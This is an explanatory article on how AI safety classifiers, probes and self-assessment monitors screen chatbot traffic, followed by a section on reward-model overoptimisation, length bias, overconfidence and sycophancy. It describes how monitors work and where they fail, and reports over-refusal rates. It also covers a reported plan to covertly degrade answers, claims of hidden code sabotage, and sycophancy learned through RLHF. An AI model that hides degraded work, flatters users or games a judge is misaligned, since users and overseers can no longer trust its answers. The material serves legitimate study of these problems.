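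If the message passes, the tuned model starts to write. It may still decline, because it was trained to refuse some requests. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks. A program that calls Claude gets the stop reason "refusal" in both cases, but after a block it also gets a category that identifies the classifier.

While the answer streams, a classifier reads each new batch of tokens and updates its estimate. If the estimate crosses the threshold halfway through, the answer stops there, and the user may already have read the first half.

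These are the main things that can happen to a message:

| Result | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Pass | The tuned model's answer |
| Refuse | A refusal, with no answer |
| Stop | An answer that breaks off partway |
| Hand over | An answer from a less capable model |
| Steer | An answer that the tuned model writes under extra instructions |
| Flag for review | The normal answer, while the conversation goes on a list for later inspection |

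A product can steer the model through the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the product can add a warning to the system prompt. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can turn off automatic switching to a less capable model. A flagged message then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

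A block discards text, a handover sends the text to another model, and steering changes the text that the model reads. None of these actions changes the tuned model's parameters at that moment, though developers may use flagged conversations in later training.

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as separate products, but according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model, and Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also shared their parameters, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks.

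### From written rules to a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but real requests for help with, say, chemical weapons are rare. Anthropic therefore generates the examples from a constitution, a written list of rules like the one in Constitutional AI. Here the examples are used to train only the classifier, not the policy.

The rules describe what is allowed and what isn't. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. Anthropic generates artificial conversations on both sides of this line and trains the classifier to tell them apart. The labels come from the rules, so nobody has to judge each conversation separately. To change what the classifier blocks, developers can edit the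 rules, generate new conversations and retrain it. But if the rules don't cover a common harmless request, the training data probably won't either.

The first version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers as they streamed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the system on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, after changes to the thresholds and training data meant to reduce false alarms. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

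### Why most alarms are false

Harmful conversations are so rare that even a false-alarm rate below 1% can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of harmful conversations and 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 1.9% of its flags would be correct.

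If $p$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Catching more harmful conversations would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier caught all 100, the share would be 2.0%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would nearly double it, to 3.7%.

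This is why a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic developed with US government experts, was 96% accurate in testing. If that means it gets 4% of both harmless and harmful conversations wrong, it would flag about 40,000 harmless conversations in the example above, along with 96 harmful ones. A program that never flagged anything would miss every harmful conversation but still be 99.99% accurate on the same traffic.

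A recent case shows how few flagged chats may remain unexplained after review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months in which conversations with contractors bypassed the blocking classifiers. Anthropic's review flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from known safety testing, and the review found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to misuse a chatbot, but 62 is still a very small number out of 133 million chats.

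One response is to raise the threshold. Suppose this lowers detection in the example to 80% and false alarms to 0.05%. The classifier now makes 80 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, so about 14% of its flags are right, but it misses 20 harmful conversations instead of 5. For half the flags to be right at 80% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.008%, or one in 12,500 harmless conversations.

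The best threshold depends on what a flag does and how much harm a miss could cause. A developer can tolerate many false alarms if a flag only queues a conversation for review, but far fewer if it cuts off the user's answer. If a miss could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer may accept many false alarms even when they cut off answers.

Another response is to check suspicious conversations twice. Suppose a classifier that uses little compute sends 95% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones to a better classifier. That is 95 harmful conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones. If the better classifier flags 95% of those harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, it flags about 90 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones, so about 15% of its flags are correct. That share is slightly higher than the one from raising the threshold, and this method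 catches 10 more harmful conversations. The better classifier uses more compute, but it reads only about 5% of the traffic.

The calculation assumes that the better classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations it receives, even though these already look suspicious. If both classifiers make the same mistakes, a second check removes few of them.

### Cheap checks before costly ones

Anthropic's newer system uses this kind of staged check. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how they arrived at it.

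The first change was to replace the two separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The reply "20 grams should be enough" is harmless after a question about salting pasta water but not after one about poisoning someone. This improved detection but required 50% more computation than the older system, because a larger model now had to process the answers.

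To save money, a classifier about a third of the size of the large one was added in front of it. The small classifier checked all the traffic and passed on about 10%. Together, the two cost about 43% as much as running the large classifier on everything (1/3 for the small one plus 1/10 for the large one). The small classifier accounted for 77% of that cost, so further savings had to come from making the first check cheaper.

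The solution was a *linear probe*, which uses numbers that the tuned model has already computed. While the model writes, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers, its *activations*, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(W \cdot \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all the layers at token $t$, $W$ contains the weights, and $b$ is a constant. A reward model computes its score in much the same way, but it has to run its own network first, while the probe uses activations from the model that is writing the answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

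The probe has to give a verdict at every token, but its training labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question, and only one turns harmful later. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm during the shared opening. The researchers avoided this by giving each token position a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

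$\bar z_t$ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm. If the score is −3 in the opening and 2 at a later point, their weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even when the whole conversation is labelled harmful. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts most of the weight on the probe's most confident false alarm. This is useful because a single high score is enough to interrupt an answer.

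In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, which the team made by fine-tuning the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict then combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's score is 1 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 31%. The probe alone would give 73%, so the classifier can cancel a mild alarm. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the external classifier agreed less than two external classifiers did, which makes combining them more useful. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers, so it would be a poor choice as the only check.

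The systems compare as follows:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The system ran as a *shadow deployment*, processing real traffic without acting on its verdicts.

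In a like-for-like comparison, the new system refused about a third fewer queries than the older one. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older system, compared with 0.05% for the new one. Anthropic announced a drop of 87% because it used the older system's published 2025 rate of 0.38%. Both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

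At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million queries produce 500 refusals. If 100 of the queries were harmful and the system refused them all, the other 400 refusals would be mistakes.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether a text is about a sensitive topic, such as biology, and a second check, which takes more computing power, runs only if it is. A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, but harmless texts such as biology homework also go on to the second check. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* that OpenAI's safeguards can take up to 16% of computing capacity.

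### Guard models anyone can run

Developers who build a chatbot on a downloaded model can also download a safety classifier, such as Qwen3Guard from Alibaba's Qwen team. It comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and in two versions. *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests the safety of Arabic language models, uses the generative version. This is a language model that reads a prompt or a finished answer and generates text that labels it safe, unsafe or controversial, names the type of harm, and indicates whether an answer is a refusal.

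The streaming version replaces the written verdict with classification layers, so it can label every token as it appears. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the product sends the user's prompt to the chatbot and the guard at the same time. One layer classifies the prompt, and the surrounding software decides whether to interrupt. If the conversation continues, another layer checks each new token of the answer. The developer decides whether to block text labeled "controversial". An app for children might block it, while a tool for novelists might let it through.

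OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from 2025, takes a written policy from the developer along with each text and reasons about whether the text breaks that policy. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model, but the reasoning makes each check slower.

### Claude Fable 5's broad filter

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model the company had withheld because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic set its classifiers to flag far more requests than it thought were dangerous. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

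Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after the launch, though Fable answered it normally soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The filter covered harmful requests, *dual-use* requests that could serve good or bad ends, and, as a safety margin, requests that were very likely harmless.

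Even a person can find it hard to tell a harmful request from a legitimate one. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) reports that in May a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus. The research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and the proposed site was a military research institute.

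Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a handover, according to early figures from Anthropic that Tech Jack Solutions reported. The rate varies widely between users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which suggests the classifiers flagged around two in five questions. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the handover rate was 100%.

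*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, defends the broad filter because Anthropic would not have released the unfiltered model to everyone, so the realistic alternative was Opus for every request. For someone whose requests rarely trigger the filter, getting Opus 5% of the time is clearly better than getting it every time. Fable with the filter made little difference to biologists, because it sent nearly all biology questions to Opus.

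Anthropic narrowed the filter in August. The company rewrote the biology rules to specify which harmless uses were exempt, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related handovers fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly pass the filter, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which by then was Opus 5. The update improved the classifier as well as loosening its threshold, because the classifier learned distinctions that the old rules had left out.

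The angriest dispute about Fable 5 was over a plan to subtly lower the quality of its answers to people who seemed to be working on frontier language models. The plan appeared in the model's system card, the document that describes its testing and safeguards. The change would "not be visible to the user". In Understanding AI's view, Anthropic was worried that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models.

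Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics said it would undermine academic research and independent testing. A researcher who gets a refusal knows that something has intervened, but one who gets a deliberately weak answer may conclude that the model is weak, or use the answer without noticing that it was weakened. Others said they could no longer trust any Claude release.

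Anthropic gave in late on the day after the announcement and agreed to send requests for help with frontier model training to Opus 4.8 and show users the switch. Users still get an answer from a less capable model, but they know it and can rephrase the question, complain or use another product.

Suspicion returned in November 2026, when developers claimed online that Claude was secretly sabotaging their machine-learning code. Anthropic denied it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026). One chief executive had asked a rival company's model whether Claude had sabotaged his code, and asking that makes a yes more likely. The claims are unproven, but hidden degradation is also hard to disprove, and the plan in the system card had made it easier to suspect.

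### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used a check that assesses conversations without blocking anything. Anthropic researchers describe it in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After Claude answers, the system adds a short hidden instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a short report, which users don't see, on whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it, whether Claude refused, and what led to the assessment. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the system runs on every Claude model released since Fable 5.

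Like LaMDA's ratings, the check takes little extra computation because the network has already processed the conversation. Prothom Alo reports that the check adds about 10 tokens and less than 2% more computation.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), describes the training. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote model reports. Supervised fine-tuning then taught Claude to produce similar ones. The loss covered only the report, so Claude didn't learn to imitate the harmful requests or the answers in the examples. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that depended on six things:

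- whether the report had the right format
- whether it correctly flagged a violation
- whether it chose the right category of harm
- whether it chose the right subcategory
- whether it correctly recorded a refusal
- how close its priority score was to the stronger model's

Self-assessment on Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't count harm that both methods miss. They also depend heavily on the model. 凤凰网 reports that, at the same false-alarm rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data, Claude still caught 80% to 90% of it, so it had evidently learned something more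 general than a list of forbidden topics.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment isn't independent. Whatever persuaded the model to help with a harmful request is still in the conversation when the same model assesses it. A small separate classifier interprets conversations less well, but it hasn't taken part in the one it is checking. O'Shei expects products to keep both. Anthropic uses both, and its ordinary classifiers still do the blocking. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

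A 1% false-alarm rate would be too high for a filter that blocked answers, because if 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of the flags will be right. But the system can wait and combine flags. According to 凤凰网, it groups them by customer every night and passes accounts with repeated serious flags to the safety team. Suppose a million harmless accounts each have 20 conversations in a day. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they produce about 200,000 false flags, but if the errors are independent, only one or two of these accounts will collect five or more flags. At a detection rate of 78%, an account with 20 harmful conversations would collect about 16 flags.

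Real errors aren't independent, because a toxicologist who sets off one false alarm will probably set off another the next day. People therefore still have to read the flagged conversations, and some business customers now have their own staff do this. In Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which opened as a public beta on 23 November 2026, an automated monitor looks for patterns across many requests and opens a case when it finds one. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reads the transcripts and tells Anthropic what it found. Anthropic receives the monitoring data but can't read the conversations.

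## What happens when the model learns to please a faulty judge?

Every learned judge makes mistakes, and a policy trained against one learns to give more of the answers the judge overrates. At first the answers still improve, because most high scores are deserved. With further training, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

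### Why the highest scores are often mistakes

Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error. Over all answers the errors average zero. Among the highest scores they don't, because an answer can reach the top by being good or by being lucky. If quality and error follow independent bell curves centred on zero, the expected quality $q$ of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

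where $e$ is the error. If both variances are 1, half of any high score is error. Best-of-64 would then return an answer with an average score of 3.3 but an average quality of only 1.7. A perfect judge would have found one with a quality of 2.3.

Random error of this kind wastes effort, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Quality falls only if the judge is badly wrong about one kind of answer. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is bad, but the judge scores it one point above all the others, which it scores equally. A test on ordinary answers would hardly reveal the fault. Best-of-64 would show the bad answer to 6% of users, and the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would give it 96% of the time.

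Training also moves the policy towards answers outside the reward model's training data, which consists of comparisons between answers that an earlier policy wrote. If the longer answer in those pairs was usually the more complete one, the reward model learns that longer is better. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, and the data contains no comparisons that show when extra length stops making an answer better.

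### The gold judge experiment

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

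They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded both judges' scores. The optimisation used only the proxy's scores. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so only PPO's own clipping constrained the policy.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by the square root of the KL divergence:

$$d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

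Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before optimisation, whose average gold score they set to 0. The average gold score $R$ then followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The $\alpha$ terms describe the early gains and the $\beta$ terms describe how quickly the proxy's errors eat them up. (These $\beta$s have nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty.)

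The peak of the best-of-n curve is where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero, so $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and the gold score there is $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$. Take invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, with a gold score of 1. The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, gives the matching number of samples:

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
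|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, a developer who drew 60,000 samples would get worse answers than one who drew 10.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 4.06$, with a KL divergence of 16 and a gold score of 1.01.

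Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

The paper's appendix shows the effect on individual answers to a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy chose among 10 samples, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it picked a pothole. The gold judge scored that answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold judge evidently had faults too.

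Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality fell, and the improvement with size was smooth enough to predict. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training a proxy on 8,000 different comparisons improved it, but repeating the same 2,000 four times made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gave better answers at the start and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller policy's.

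Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same gain. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly two different methods have optimized a policy. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score.

The experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and the judge that labelled its data. Real training also has a gap between the labels and what people want. The gold judge came from the same family of models as the proxies, which may have made its preferences unusually easy for them to learn.

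Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods like DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The win rates followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, which fit the data with half the error of a simple quadratic.

### How much optimisation the data can support

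Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat answers as draws from a bell curve of quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that a policy's average improvement $\Delta$ can't exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

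where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt.

Each term in the minimum is a separate limit. A policy that stays within $K$ of its starting point can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with a perfect judge. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above average, so with $N \approx 2pM$, the policy can't learn anything better than that from the data.

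The allowance for $K$ should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The gold judge is again a model, so the test is good evidence about learning from a judge's labels, but it doesn't show whether those labels are right.

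### Longer answers

The best-documented fault of reward models is their tendency to score longer answers higher. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data: web questions from WebGPT, technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, and conversations with artificially generated preferences (RLCD). They sorted the answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. Any gain beyond that came from the shift to longer answers.

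They also ran PPO with no learned judge at all. The reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared the results with the supervised model's answers:

| Data | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned judge | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
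| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A policy rewarded only for length did about as well as one trained with a reward model. This may be partly because the simulated annotators also like long answers, but that can't explain everything. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the supervised model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than the length-only policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding or repeating itself, so it had to reach the target length by adding description.

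The fault was mostly in the reward models. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, because it had relied mostly on length. Another change to the reward model's training halved the correlation between score and length without reducing accuracy, so the problem was partly fixable even then.

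### Confident answers

Reward models can also learn to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined base models, tuned models, reward models and preference data to find out why chatbots sound overconfident. They identified RLHF as a key contributor and reported that the people who labelled the preference data were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

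Zhou and colleagues also asked people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard question about capital cities or look it up. When the answer was plain, with neither a hedge nor a claim of certainty, people relied on it nearly 90% of the time, about as often as when it began with something like "I'm certain". When the answer began with a hedge, about 90% chose to look it up. A policy that drops its hedges therefore sounds certain to users even if it never claims to be. When the researchers asked nine chatbots from 2023 to express their confidence, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

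*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models have a similar fault with numerical confidence scores. When researchers added a score to the end of existing answers, the reward models gave higher marks to answers with high scores.

A program that checks answers doesn't solve this, because a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize overclaiming. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models trained with this reward became more overconfident than those trained with any other scheme in the comparison. Some of the other schemes used the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. A model that gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence loses 0.81, compared with 0.36 at 60% confidence.

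### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer, even tentatively, lowered accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

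Sharma and colleagues tested whether preference data encourages this. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from those features. People favoured truthful answers, but they also favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was among the strongest predictors. Any single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points.

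The reward model behind Claude 2 also had a mixed record. The researchers wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, then compared the reward model's scores for truthful answers and for persuasive sycophantic answers selected from thousands of attempts. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

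Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling reduced two of the three kinds that the researchers measured, but biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

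Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) point out that agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. They graded how much the answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

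For mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The difference may come from who labelled the answers and what they thought their task was. If so, a developer could make the judge less sycophantic by choosing annotators and instructions carefully.

### How a weak preference becomes a strong habit

A small bias in the data can still produce a large one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. If the original policy agrees with a user's false belief with probability $p$, training changes that probability by

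$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that agree with the user, $m_0$ is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty.

Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model then scores it $\log(55/45) \approx 0.2$ higher. If the policy agreed 20% of the time before training, it will agree 23% of the time with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$. With the weaker penalty $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the policy's odds of agreeing by $(55/45)^{10} \approx 7.4$, so it will agree 65% of the time. The same multiplier would raise a policy that agreed only 0.1% of the time to 0.7%, so a model that already gives the correct answer almost every time is fairly safe.

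The direction can also depend on the strength of the penalty. If a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores, they dominate $m_1$ when the penalty is weak, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Training would then reduce sycophancy under a strong penalty but increase it under a weak one, which may partly explain the mixed results with Claude 2.

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias toward agreement in public reward models. They took many questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The best-known example in a released product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, covered in the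 next section.

### Staying close to the starting point

The usual defence is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near answers that the judge can assess. In the gold judge experiment, however, the penalty only slowed the policy's movement. Policies that had moved equally far from their starting point had about the same gold score with or without the penalty, so Gao and colleagues compare it to stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

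Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty. On WebGPT, answers then averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, but 85% of the remaining gain in reward came from length, and the simulated annotators preferred the answers less often. On RLCD, the answers didn't get shorter. The penalty did help in the runs that rewarded only length, where removing it lowered the win rate on RLCD from 64% to 51%.

A penalty and early stopping both require a developer to guess where the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues could see the gold score, but a developer sees only the proxy's score, which rises both before and after the peak. To find the peak, the developer needs fresh human judgements or another independent test during training.

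### Several judges and fresh comparisons

If one judge overrates an answer by accident, another may not, so developers can train several judges and combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. Suppose three judges give one answer 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and another answer 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0. Both average 1.2, but the lowest scores are 1.1 and 0.2, so the policy gains little from an answer that only one judge overrates. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which groups of judges or deliberately pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation. This works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Judges trained on the same labels will probably all favour long answers, and Christian and colleagues' work on Llama and Gemma suggests that judges built from the same parent model share its preferences.

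Another remedy is to stop from time to time, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their own curve. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh judge, the gains add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k)$$

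In the earlier example, one round to $d = 4.06$ gave a gold score of 1.01. Four rounds over the same total distance would give 2.42. This estimate assumes that the distances from each round add up, that every new judge is as good as the first, and that the labels are correct. It must fail for very large $k$, because otherwise the gains would have no limit. If labellers favour agreement, each new judge will learn the same preference from them.

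### Repairing the judge

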